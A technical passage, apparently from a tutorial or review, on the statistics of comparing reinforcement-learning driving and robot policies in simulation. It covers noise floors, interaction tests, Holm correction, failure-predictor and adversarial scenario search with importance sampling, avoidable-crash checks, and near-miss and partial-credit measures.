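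Two kinds of rerun separate the simulator's noise from the policy's. A rerun with identical seeds checks the simulator. In *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), 283 of 293 such reruns of robot policies were bit-for-bit identical. When Sheng and colleagues also fixed the seed for the policy's random choices, each of 100 scenes had the same outcome in all three runs. The CARLA driving simulator has been less repeatable. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between runs with the same starting conditions, and *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a later study in which about a third of CARLA scenarios were potentially unreliable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes in such systems, including communication delays and variation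 in neural network response times.

If a policy crashes in exactly the same scenarios when it is run twice with identical seeds, that shows only that the simulator is repeatable. To measure how much the policy's crashes depend on luck, the tester has to run it again with new seeds.

Suppose the tester runs both policies with one set of seeds and again with another. Comparing each policy's two runs gives its disagreement with itself. Comparing the first policy's run on one set with the second policy's run on the other gives the disagreement between policies, with luck that is equally unmatched. If the policies crash in a given scenario with probabilities p and q, the expected disagreements are

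- first policy with itself: 2p(1 − p)
- second policy with itself: 2q(1 − q)
- between the policies: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves (p − q)². Averaged over a suite, the excess disagreement is therefore the mean squared difference between the two policies' crash probabilities. Differences in opposite directions can't cancel out, as they can in the difference in averages, so the excess is zero only if the policies have the same crash probability in every scenario.

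In the contested merges of the worked example, where the crash probabilities are 50% and 25%, the two policies disagree half the time. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it looks, because the under-trained policy also disagrees with itself half the time. The well-trained one disagrees with itself 37.5% of the time, so the average noise floor is 43.75%. The excess is 6.25 points, which is the square of the difference between the crash probabilities (0.25²). With the pedestrian, the policies disagree 41% of the time, compared with an average noise floor of 28%.

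In a random sample of normal driving, chance would produce nearly 2,000 disagreements per 100,000 episodes and the excess would add about 15, so the comparison has to use the suite.

The same issue arises when researchers compare separately trained language models. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) grouped problems by how hard they were for each model. The groups overlapped by 75% between models trained with different seeds, but by only 80% between two tests of the same model. Random variation in testing could therefore account for about four fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs.

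Conditions can also drift between sessions. Sheng and colleagues ran identical code eleven times on the same 324 episodes, and the highest and lowest success rates differed by 14.5 percentage points, compared with about 9 expected from chance if the episodes were independent. Alternating the two policies within a session keeps drift from being mistaken for a difference between them.

### Testing for an interaction

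With several runs per scenario, the tester can check whether the gap between the policies' crash rates changes from one scenario to another. Statisticians call such a change an interaction between policy and scenario. If the average crash rates are equal, any difference between the failure profiles must be an interaction, because a gap that was the same in every scenario would have to be zero.

Suppose a suite has 100 scenarios and each policy runs each one ten times, with new seeds every time. In half the scenarios the first policy crashes 30% of the time and the second 10%, and in the other half the rates are the other way round. Each policy crashes in about 200 of its 1,000 episodes, so the averages reveal nothing. The tester can find the difference as follows:

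1. For each scenario, subtract the second policy's crash rate from the first's and square the result.
2. Average the squares over all scenarios. Here the expected value is 0.07.
3. Within each scenario, shuffle the 20 outcomes at random between the two policies and recalculate the average. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an average at least as large as the real one.

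Shuffling gives about 0.032 on average and almost never comes near 0.07, so the test would easily detect this difference. Its null hypothesis is that the policies have the same crash probability in every scenario, so a difference in average crash rates can also trigger it. Subtracting the average gap from each scenario's gap before squaring removes most of that effect.

A test for an interaction between policy and scenario class doesn't need repeated runs of the same scenario, because different scenarios in a class can serve as the repeats. The conclusion then applies to the class as a whole, and individual scenarios within it may still differ.

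Repeated runs are less useful for comparing averages. With n scenarios and r runs of each, the variance of the average gap is (T + v/r)/n, where T is the variance of the true gap across scenarios and v is the variance that chance adds to a single pair of runs. For a fixed number of episodes, this is smallest with one run per scenario. Repeats help when new scenarios are hard to get. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example that compares two training runs of a language model on a fixed set of 500 coding problems. The standard error from the choice of problems was about a sixth of the error from randomness in the answers, so averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total error to about a quarter of its single-answer size.

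Repeats of a scenario, like other grouped episodes, can't count as separate pairs in McNemar's test. Sheng and colleagues ran each scene three times and computed their intervals by resampling whole scenes.

Pass-or-fail verdicts are especially noisy. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) trained networks with many seeds to solve small mazes, then separated real differences between them from test noise. For networks with memory, noise accounted for 16% of the variance in final scores but 76% of the variance in verdicts on whether a network had learned the task. Retesting the same checkpoints changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. A tester should therefore compare crash rates in each class instead of counting how many classes each policy passes.

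### Many classes, many false alarms

A tester who compares two identical policies in 20 classes, each at the 5% level, should expect one false alarm. If the classes are independent, the chance of at least one is 64%.

Abbas and Seraj found such a false alarm when they ran the same policy twice from each of 16 starting points on a task with a box of butter. The policy succeeded from 14 of the starting points in the first round and 8 in the second, a difference with a p-value of 0.031. This was one of dozens of comparisons in their study.

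The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, in each class. Holm's method gives the same protection and sometimes detects more differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/20, the second with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. When Abbas and Seraj asked seven AI agents to repair one robot task each, the best repair had a p-value of 0.0037. Holm's method multiplies the smallest of seven p-values by seven, which gives 0.026, so the result remained significant.

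Without pairing, detecting the difference in dense merges takes about 820 merges per policy at the 0.0025 level, up from 430, and the other 19 scenario classes need similar increases.

Treating the first comparison as a screen and confirming its findings on fresh scenarios often takes fewer runs. If merges look suspicious, the tester writes down which policy should do worse on them, then runs both policies on about 430 new merges. A single prediction needs no correction for the original 20 classes, and a false alarm from the screen has a 2.5% chance of recurring in the predicted direction. If the screen flags several classes, the tester divides the 5% among those.

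The estimate of the difference should also come from the fresh scenarios, because choosing a class by its result biases the estimate in the same way as choosing the best checkpoint. In an early round of 768 episode pairs, the program that Sheng and colleagues tested raised success by 6.9 percentage points across four tasks. In 3,888 new pairs, with the same settings and an analysis planned in advance, the gain was 3.9 points, nearly all of it from the hammering task.

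## Searching for the scenarios that separate the policies

A suite can only reveal weaknesses in the situations it contains. If nobody had thought to include pedestrians who step out from behind vehicles, the tester in the worked example would find the difference in dense merges but miss the larger difference with pedestrians. Random testing would take a long time to find it, because such pedestrians are rare. A search program can be much faster, because it uses earlier crashes, or the results of the tests so far, to choose the next scenario.

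### Predicting where a policy will crash

A well-trained policy may crash too rarely for its own crashes to show where it is weak. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by learning from the failures of earlier versions of the policy. One policy they tested at DeepMind, which kept a simulated human figure standing, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Testing the finished policy for 300,000 episodes, more than its entire training took, would produce only two or three falls. But the policy had fallen far more often earlier in training, and the training program could record those falls without running extra episodes.

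The search works as follows:

1. During training, the program logs each episode's starting situation, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration in the policy's actions, and whether the episode ended in failure. The researchers discard the beginning of training, when the policy fails very often.
2. A neural network learns from the log to predict the probability of failure.
3. To test the finished policy, the tester draws a batch of starting situations at their normal frequencies and calculates the predicted probability for each. The batches contained 1,000 situations for a driving task and 10,000 for the humanoid.
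4. The tester runs the policy in the situation with the highest prediction. If the policy doesn't fail, the tester draws a new batch and tries again.

Prediction takes much less time than simulation, so the batches can be large. Drawing a new batch each time limits the effect of prediction errors, since one situation with a wrongly high prediction can't take up the whole search.

### Recovering the average crash rate

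The share of crashes in such a search greatly exaggerates the crash rate in normal driving. Importance sampling corrects for this by counting a crash for less if the tester chose its scenario more often than normal driving would produce it. Let f(x) be the normal frequency of scenario x, q(x) the frequency with which the tester chooses it, and C either 1 for a crash or 0 for no crash. After n episodes, the estimated average crash rate is

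R̂ = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] Cᵢ

If the tester runs a scenario ten times as often as it normally occurs, each crash there counts as a tenth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased for any q that gives every scenario with a possible crash some chance of selection. The choice of q affects only the variance, which for a single episode is

Σ f(x)² p(x) / q(x) − R²

where p(x) is the policy's crash probability in scenario x and R is its true average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at least (Σ f(x)√p(x))², and it reaches that minimum when q(x) is proportional to f(x)√p(x). Of two equally common scenarios, one with four times the crash probability should therefore get twice as many tests.

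Sampling in proportion to p(x) instead of its square root may be no better than random testing. If every scenario has some chance of a crash, setting q(x) to f(x)p(x)/R gives a variance of R − R², the same as random testing. The tester sees many more crashes, but the occasional crash in a scenario where crashes are unlikely has such a large weight that the estimate is no more precise. The square root makes no difference when the scenario fully determines the outcome, because p(x) is then either 0 or 1.

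The tester draws scenarios at their normal frequencies and runs each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted crash probability. Uesato and colleagues also allow exponents other than 1/2. A higher exponent may work better if the predictor overestimates the danger, and a lower one if it underestimates the danger.

The savings depend on how precisely the predictor can locate the crashes. A predictor that could distinguish only the three scenario classes of the worked example would save at most the 8% of episodes given earlier. Suppose instead that all the under-trained policy's routine crashes came from 2% of routine scenarios, where it crashed 45% of the time. If the predictor could identify those scenarios, the tester would need about 1/55 as many episodes as with random sampling.

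### How much testing the predictor saved

The driving task used TORCS, a racing simulator. The starting situation was the shape of the track, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the humanoid task, the starting situation was a standing pose, and a fall counted as a failure. The researchers evaluated five trained policies on each task, measuring how many episodes it took to find one failure and how many it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

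| Task | Random testing | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a driving failure (median) | 1,000 episodes | 5 |
| Find a humanoid failure (median) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Batches ten times as large further reduced the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, to 3 for driving and 11 for the humanoid. The reduction is smaller for estimating a failure rate because the tester has to sample all the policy's kinds of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first one. Training the predictor took about 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Finding a humanoid failure then took about 6 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

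A simpler method is to rerun the starting situations that caused failures in training, beginning with the most recent. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one of the five policies, it found no falls, although random testing did find some. That policy had learned to handle the poses it once fell from, but it could still fall from others. Passing a rerun of old failures is therefore poor evidence that more training has removed a weakness.

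The driving task had no other vehicles, and 12 numbers were enough to describe a track. A merge in dense traffic depends on many more variables and on what the other drivers do, so a tester shouldn't expect the same savings there.

### Ranking fifty checkpoints

Uesato and colleagues also tested whether the method could find the most reliable of many checkpoints. They saved 50 humanoid checkpoints at even intervals, leaving out the beginning of training. They estimated each checkpoint's failure rate with random testing and with the predictor, and each time selected the checkpoint with the lowest estimate. When several checkpoints tied, usually because none had failed, they averaged the true failure rates of the tied checkpoints, as if choosing one at random.

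To find out how good the choices were, they measured each checkpoint's failure rate separately over 160,000 random episodes. This took 8 million episodes and 231 days of processor time, far more than a tester could normally use.

By the end of the random testing, 36 of the 50 checkpoints had never failed, so they could not be ranked. The test had used 500,000 episodes, more than the training run. Divided evenly, that is only 10,000 episodes per checkpoint, and by the rule of three, a checkpoint that completes 10,000 episodes without failing could still have a failure rate as high as about one in 3,300. When the tester used the predictor, the weak checkpoints soon failed. The checkpoint selected this way lasted over three times as many episodes between failures as the one selected by random testing.

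The threefold figure is conservative in one respect, because the researchers gave two checkpoints that never failed in their 160,000 episodes a failure rate of one in 160,000 instead of zero. But the measured rates of the best checkpoints are rough, because a policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes would be expected to fall only once or twice in 160,000. The averages across tied checkpoints are more reliable, and the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds.

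This experiment comes close to directly testing whether similar measured averages can hide a weaker checkpoint, and here they did. But it compared overall failure rates, so it doesn't show whether the weak checkpoints fell from different poses or just fell more often from the same ones.

The researchers found that later checkpoints were not always more robust, so choosing the last one would have been a poor strategy. Their explanation is that failures were too rare during training for the program to reduce them steadily. Some of the variation must also be noise, because there were so few falls. A tester comparing an early and a late checkpoint should search for failures in both, because the late one may have weaknesses that the early one lacks.

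### Do early and late policies fail in the same places?

The predictor learns mostly from early failures, so it is useful for a late policy only if that policy fails in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the crash probability factors into two parts:

p(x, t) = g(x) × h(t)

Here g(x) depends only on the scenario and h(t) only on the stage of training, so more training changes the crash probability by the same proportion in every scenario. A predictor that has learned g ranks the scenarios correctly for every checkpoint. An error in h multiplies all the predictions by the same number, which changes neither the ranking nor the relative sampling frequencies.

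If this were exactly true, two checkpoints with equal averages would have the same crash probability in every scenario. The worked example breaks this assumption, because the under-trained policy's crash probability is 0.95 times the well-trained one's in routine driving, 2 times in merges and 10 times with the pedestrian. The predictor can learn such changes in principle, because the stage of training is one of its inputs, but it has few failures from late in training to learn from.

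If the predictor overestimates the danger of a scenario, the tester wastes some episodes. An underestimate is worse because the tester can miss a weakness. Suppose the late policy has a new weakness in a class that makes up 0.1% of driving, where it crashes 40% of the time, but the predicted crash probability is only 0.01%. With the worked example's other crash probabilities, the tester would run that class in about one episode in 10,000, compared with one in 1,000 under random testing. A few thousand guided episodes would probably miss the weakness, and the estimated crash rate would then be about 0.04 percentage points too low.

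A predictor trained on early failures may therefore make the early policy look worse because it is better at finding that policy's failures. To guard against this, the tester can give both policies the same search budget and run both in every scenario found for either. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at most doubles the number of episodes compared with random testing alone.

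Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly check the assumption in *DreamTest*. They took starting situations that training programs had logged and reran them once with the finished policy. The tasks were parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright and driving a simulated car called DonkeyCar from camera images.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
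| Outcomes that changed | 2.0% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Changed from failure to pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Changed from pass to failure | 20 | 406 | 291 |

The percentages of changed outcomes are small only because most episodes passed both times. The finished policy passed in about 60% of the situations logged as failures in parking and with the humanoid, and in 40% of those in DonkeyCar. Of its own failures, about 30% in parking, 57% with the humanoid and 44% in DonkeyCar were in situations logged as passes. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance from the previous section, is about 0.5 for parking, 0.4 for the humanoid and 0.5 for DonkeyCar.

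Early and late policies therefore share many more failures than unrelated policies would, but the log does not reliably predict whether a late policy will fail in a particular situation. Some of the changes are due to chance, but we can't tell how much without repeated runs of the finished policy. The failure rate also barely changed for the humanoid, from 7.0% to 6.6%, and rose in DonkeyCar, so these reruns are not a clean comparison of a weak policy with a strong one.

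### Counting new failures

*DreamTest* also replaces the simple predictor with a world model, a network that learns from the training log how an episode unfolds step by step. The world model generates several imagined episodes from a starting situation, and their average predicted failure is the situation's score. Xu and colleagues then ran the 50 most promising situations from each search in the real simulator. Their best searches found on average 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best searches using older predictors. The humanoid difference could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one failure in parking and DonkeyCar and at most four with the humanoid.

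Only failures missing from the training log counted as new. This matters because many search programs start from logged failures and alter them slightly. In one set of DonkeyCar searches, the policy failed in about 37 of the 50 situations, but 33 of those were exact copies of logged failures. Near-copies can inflate the count too. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) tries to avoid them by making variety a second goal of the search, alongside predicted failure. A tester comparing two policies should likewise count distinct kinds of failure, treating thirty versions of one bad merge as evidence of one weakness.

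### Searching through traffic and sensor errors

A search over starting situations leaves later events to chance, but other methods choose those events too, such as when another car changes lane. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to control the environment at every step, and used importance weights to correct the estimated failure rate for the adversary's choices. In a small grid world where the policy failed about 0.4% of the time, the estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for random testing.

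Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments. To address the curse of rarity described earlier, they removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the rare dangerous ones would not be lost in noise. They reported that this method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the estimated crash rate.

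Studies that make traffic more dangerous do not always apply such a correction. In *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), riskier traffic raised collision rates on a one-way road from 1.7–4.5% to 7.9–20%. The higher rates make testing more efficient, but they are rates for the altered traffic.

The best search method depends on the scenario. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned adversary with cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples manoeuvres and shifts towards those that came closest to causing a crash. The adversary had to make the vehicles behind it crash while staying safe. On a multi-lane highway, the learned adversary found about 155 failures per 1,000 samples and cross-entropy search found about 118. With a single-lane line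 of vehicles, the learned adversary found 104 and cross-entropy search found 528. A tester who finds no failures with one method should therefore try another before concluding that there are none.

The adversary may also need to change with the policy. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) argues that as a policy improves, its failures move into rarer situations that a fixed adversary no longer finds. The method therefore keeps retraining the adversary against the current policy. It favours traffic movements that are plausible and give the policy a low reward, so it can also find failures other than collisions.

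Comparing two checkpoints this way means training a separate adversary against each and running both policies against both adversaries. If the early policy crashes more often than the late one against both adversaries, it is probably weaker in that kind of traffic. If each policy crashes mainly against its own adversary, they have different weaknesses. Testing both policies only against an adversary trained against the early policy would favour the late one.

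### Searching for a difference directly

A differential search looks for scenarios in which one policy crashes and the other does not. Many other searches find crashes that both policies would have, which don't help to separate them. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) built a differential search to compare TCAS, a collision warning system for pilots that was in use at the time, with a prototype of its successor, ACAS X.

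The search program runs two copies of a simulated encounter with the same random seeds, identical except for the warning system. It receives a reward when the tested system has a near-collision, which means the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft, so closer calls score better. The same terms have the opposite sign for the other system. Another term favours likely events, because almost any system can fail if the other aircraft behaves strangely enough. Reinforcement learning looks for the sequence of seeds with the highest total reward.

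Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, keeping the ten highest-scoring paths from each encounter. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near-collision, and they came from 10 encounters. The opposite search, also of 2,700 encounters, found 39 such paths from 22 encounters.

On large sets of simulated encounters, a version of ACAS X had a 17% to 54% lower probability of a near-collision than TCAS, but the search still found cases where it did worse. ACAS X tends to issue alerts later, which avoids unnecessary ones but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Searching only for cases where one system did worse would have missed the other's weaknesses. The same applies to two driving checkpoints, because longer training may make a policy better with pedestrians but slightly worse in routine traffic.

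A tester who has failure predictors for both policies can do a differential search with fewer runs. They score each scenario by the difference between the two predicted crash probabilities, then run both policies where the difference is largest. In the worked example, the score is 0.36 for the pedestrian (40% minus 4%) and 0.05 for dense merges (10% minus 5%). The probability that the first policy crashes and the second doesn't would be a worse score, because it is 0.25 both when each policy crashes half the time and when the first crashes a quarter of the time and the second never does.

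Differential searches are especially prone to selecting scenarios by luck. If two identical policies each crash half the time, the first will crash and the second won't in a quarter of their paired runs, which is the result that counts as a difference. A search through thousands of scenarios will therefore select many by chance. The tester should rerun each promising scenario with new seeds and discard the runs that led to its selection. Running the whole search on two copies of the same checkpoint also helps, because any differences it finds are false alarms.

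Differences in the policies' actions can suggest which scenarios to test. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a program that runs two policies in parallel and records the situations in which they would act differently. But policies often disagree without either being unsafe. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) reports disagreements even between policies trained on the same reward for the same amount of time. A disagreement is therefore a reason to run the scenario and check whether the difference affects crashes.

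### Discarding crashes that no policy could avoid

An adversary with too much freedom can drive straight into the tested car. *SaFeR* (2026) notes that unconstrained searches easily produce inevitable or physically implausible collisions, while strict limits on the adversary can make the tests too easy. The tester therefore needs a way to tell which crashes the policy could have avoided.

Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, did this by rewinding each simulation to two seconds before the collision and running it again. They first tried up to 100 other settings of the same planner. If none avoided the collision, they let a separate policy trained to avoid danger take over. The other vehicles could react to the new behaviour, as they were not replaying a recording. The researchers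 ran 15,000 simulations in each of four conditions, varying the scene and the range of behaviour among the other drivers:

| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoided with new settings | Avoided only by the safe policy | Not avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns across | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
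| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The share of collisions that no policy avoided ranged from 10% to 48%, so raw collision counts can be misleading. In some of these collisions, another car had left its course and headed for the tested one. But none of this proves the crashes were unavoidable, because a better driver than the safe policy might have avoided them.

Physical formulas are quicker to apply. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any instant, the car had at least 5 metres of space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance. For a car travelling at speed v, in metres per second, that distance in metres is

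v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5

At 14 metres per second, the formula gives 16.6 metres. It leaves out reaction time, and a car with a clear road ten seconds before the crash would pass the test even if the danger was impossible to foresee. The paper therefore treats the result as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a flaw the developers could correct.

Whether a crash counts as unavoidable also depends on when the check begins. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 14 metres ahead of a car. At 14 metres per second, a car braking at 6.5 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time. At 10 metres per second, it would need less than 8 metres. If the check begins when the pedestrian appears, the faster car's crash counts as unavoidable, although a policy that slowed near parked vehicles would have prevented it. Longer training might teach this habit, so a tester who discarded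 such crashes could miss the clearest difference between the checkpoints.

The verdict can also depend on the standard of good driving. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) therefore compares three reference models on the same 408 generated collisions. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) instead tries a set of candidate paths and discards a scenario if they all lead to a collision.

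The simplest way to check that a crash is avoidable is to see whether any available policy can pass the scenario from the start. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run a group of policies on each candidate test. They give a test a difficulty score of zero if every policy fails it, and otherwise score it by the share of policies that fail. A differential search needs no separate check, because if one policy repeatedly survives a scenario, the crash must be avoidable. There is also no need to choose the point in the scenario at which to begin checking, since the surviving policy runs from the start and may have slowed long before the danger appeared.

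### From a found scenario to a frequency

If a search finds a crash that recurs when the tester reruns the scenario, that proves the policy has a weakness, but not how often the weakness would cause a crash in normal driving. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in a scene where another vehicle moves into its lane. They added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. In 2,000 episodes with random errors, the truck never crashed.

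Two guided searches then produced very different crash rates for the same truck. Adaptive stress testing, in which a learned adversary chose the errors, caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 episodes. A diffusion model, trained on the most dangerous error sequences found so far, caused nine crashes in 300, or 3%. The adversary's errors were much less likely under the researchers' noise model, and it tended to repeat one pattern. In shorter trial runs, changing only the adversary's learning rate moved its crash rate between 3% and 96%. The crash rate therefore depends on the search as well as the truck, so a tester can't compare two policies by the share of searches that end in a crash.

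Whether the crashes were avoidable also matters. In four of the diffusion model's nine crashes, the truck would have needed to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

To estimate how much a weakness matters, the tester first varies details of the scenario that exposed it, such as speeds, distances and timing, to see how wide a class of scenarios causes a crash. If the policy crashes only at one exact combination, that class is very narrow. Warner and colleagues changed the target distance for the cut-in by 5 metres in either direction, and the trained adversary caused a crash in all 100 episodes of each version. The weakness was therefore not confined to one exact distance, although the adversary was still choosing unlikely errors.

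The tester then runs both policies on fresh scenarios from the class and uses recordings of normal driving to estimate how often the class occurs. As before, multiplying this frequency by the difference in crash probability gives the effect on the average. Suppose 100,000 recorded episodes contained no pedestrian stepping out from behind a vehicle. The rule of three would then put the frequency below about 0.003%. With the crash probabilities of the worked example, the weakness would raise the under-trained policy's average crash rate by less than about 0.001 percentage points relative to the well-trained policy's.

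If the search uses known sampling frequencies, the tester can use importance weights to estimate the rate directly. The tester runs both policies on the same sampled scenarios and replaces C in the estimator with the difference between their outcomes. Sampling is then most efficient when each scenario's sampling probability is proportional to its normal frequency times the square root of the probability that the two outcomes differ. The usual confidence intervals can be too narrow if a few crashes have very large weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of samples. A tester should still report the largest weights, because a single crash that counts as hundreds can determine the result of the comparison.

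## Using behaviour that falls short of a crash

Even in a well-chosen suite, most episodes end without a crash. In the dense merges of the worked example, the under-trained policy avoids a crash in 90% of episodes and the well-trained one in 95%. All those episodes count the same when crash rates are compared, whether the car merged with room to spare or missed another car by centimetres.

Counting near misses as well as crashes can make a difference between the policies much easier to detect. Suppose the under-trained policy has a crash or a near miss in 40% of dense merges and the well-trained one in 20%. The ratio is two to one, as it is for crashes alone, but by the formula given earlier a tester would need only about 80 merges per policy instead of 430. If the rates were 40% and 35%, the tester would need about 1,500 per policy. Counting a more frequent event helps only if its frequency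 differs enough between the policies.

### Measuring how close a policy came

Time to collision, introduced earlier, is the most common near-miss measure. For a car following another, *AgentDrive* (2026) gives the formula

TTC = (x₂ − x₁) / (v₁ − v₂)

where x₁ and v₁ are the position and speed of the car behind, and x₂ and v₂ those of the car ahead. A car travelling at 14 metres per second, 14 metres behind one travelling at 7, has a time to collision of 2 seconds. The tester records the lowest value in each episode and counts episodes below a threshold. Thresholds vary widely. *AgentDrive* uses 1 second for a near miss and 0.5 seconds for an unsafe event, while Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, a review of such measures, give 1.5 seconds as a common choice. As with the margin in an equivalence test, the tester should choose the threshold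 before seeing the results.

The formula works only while the car behind is faster. A car following two metres behind another at the same speed has no defined time to collision, although it would crash if the other car braked. A modified version includes both cars' accelerations, so it gives a value once the car ahead starts to brake. For crossing and turning, a two-dimensional version predicts where each road user's outline will be and finds when the outlines first overlap. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that the one-dimensional and two-dimensional values can differ by about 20% even below 1.5 seconds.

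Post-encroachment time is the interval between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it. It needs no prediction, but it can be measured only after both have passed. A tester can therefore use it to analyse finished episodes, but it cannot be used to warn a driver. It can fail to detect a near miss that ended in an emergency stop, because the second road user may enter the patch long after the first has left.

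Other measures cover more of the drive:

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping-distance ratio | Distance to the point of conflict, divided by the car's shortest stopping distance (below 1, the car cannot stop in time) | Room to steer around the danger |
| Distance to the road edge | Smallest gap between the car and the edge | Whether the street is so narrow that a small gap is normal |
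| Hard braking | Moments when the car slows by more than, say, 3 metres per second squared | A car that should have braked and didn't |
| Rule violations | Red lights, stop signs, driving against traffic | Dangerous driving within the rules |
| Progress | Share of the route completed | Risks taken along the way |
| Partial success | Share of a task's steps completed | Whether the missing step was the one that mattered |

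### How many trials graded outcomes save

The best evidence on how much testing these measures can save comes from robot arms. *Beyond Binary Success*, by Snyder and colleagues, introduces N-SCORE, a sequential test that accepts any score between 0 and 1. If the scores give partial credit, the test's running measure of the evidence changes even when both policies fail the task, as long as one completes more steps than the other. After each pair of trials, the test uses the scores so far to update ξ, the weight it gives to the difference in scores. It chooses the value that it estimates would make the measure grow fastest if the new policy is better.

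The test's limit on false alarms holds however the scores are distributed, provided that the trials are independent and run under the same conditions.

Snyder and colleagues applied the test to results from an earlier study that compared two policies, one pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned, and the other trained from scratch on a single task. Each task had six to eight levels of partial credit, fixed before the trials. The table shows how many trials per policy the test needed at the 5% level, and how many STEP, the earlier sequential test for success and failure, needed. A dash means the test reached no decision within 200 trials per policy in simulation or 50 on real robots.

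| Task | Partial credit, N-SCORE | Success or failure, STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Dump vegetables (simulated) | 38 | 154 |
| Put container (simulated) | 33 | 169 |
| Put fruit (simulated) | 10 | 40 |
| Separate fruit (simulated) | 18 | 77 |
| Turn upside down (simulated) | – | – |
| Cut apple (real) | 29 | – |
| Clean litter (real) | 36 | – |
| Clear counter (real) | 16 | 23 |
| Set up breakfast (real) | 12 | 15 |
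| Bike rotor (real) | – | – |

Counting both policies, the simulated comparisons took 598 trials with partial credit, 53% fewer than the 1,280 needed with STEP. On real robots, they took 286 trials with partial credit, 24% fewer than the 376 needed with STEP. The paper's headline figure of 70% compares the 598 simulated trials with the 2,000 originally planned, so it depends on the size of that plan. The reductions come from the richer scores rather than a better test, since N-SCORE needed 1,488 simulated trials when given only successes and failures, more than STEP.

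Partial credit can also favour the policy that succeeds less often, because N-SCORE compares average scores. A robot that always completes four of eight steps averages 50% but never succeeds, while one that completes all eight steps in 40% of trials and none in the rest averages 40%. In driving, a score that rewards wide margins could favour a policy that leaves more room in easy merges but crashes more in hard ones. Testers should therefore report crashes separately, even if they use the graded score to decide when to stop testing.

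### Two planners with almost the same score

On interPlan, the suite of rare situations described earlier, Distelzweig and colleagues found a near-tie between the rule-based planner PDM and a self-play policy. The parts of the score show how differently they drive:

| | PDM | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 41.68 | 42.10 |
| No at-fault collision | 91.25 | 90.00 |
| Time to collision within bounds | 90.00 | 65.00 |
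| Comfort | 93.75 | 11.25 |
| Driving direction | 100 | 61.25 |
| Stayed on the drivable area | 100 | 93.75 |
| Progress along the route | 44.91 | 69.62 |

The self-play policy covered much more of the route, which made up for its lower scores elsewhere. interPlan has only 80 scenarios, so the difference in collision scores equals one scenario. If each scenario counts as a pass or a fail, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 8 points in the self-play policy's favour to 10 points in PDM's. The collision scores therefore can't show which planner is safer, or that they are equally safe. The difference in time-to-collision scores equals 20 scenarios, far more than chance would explain.

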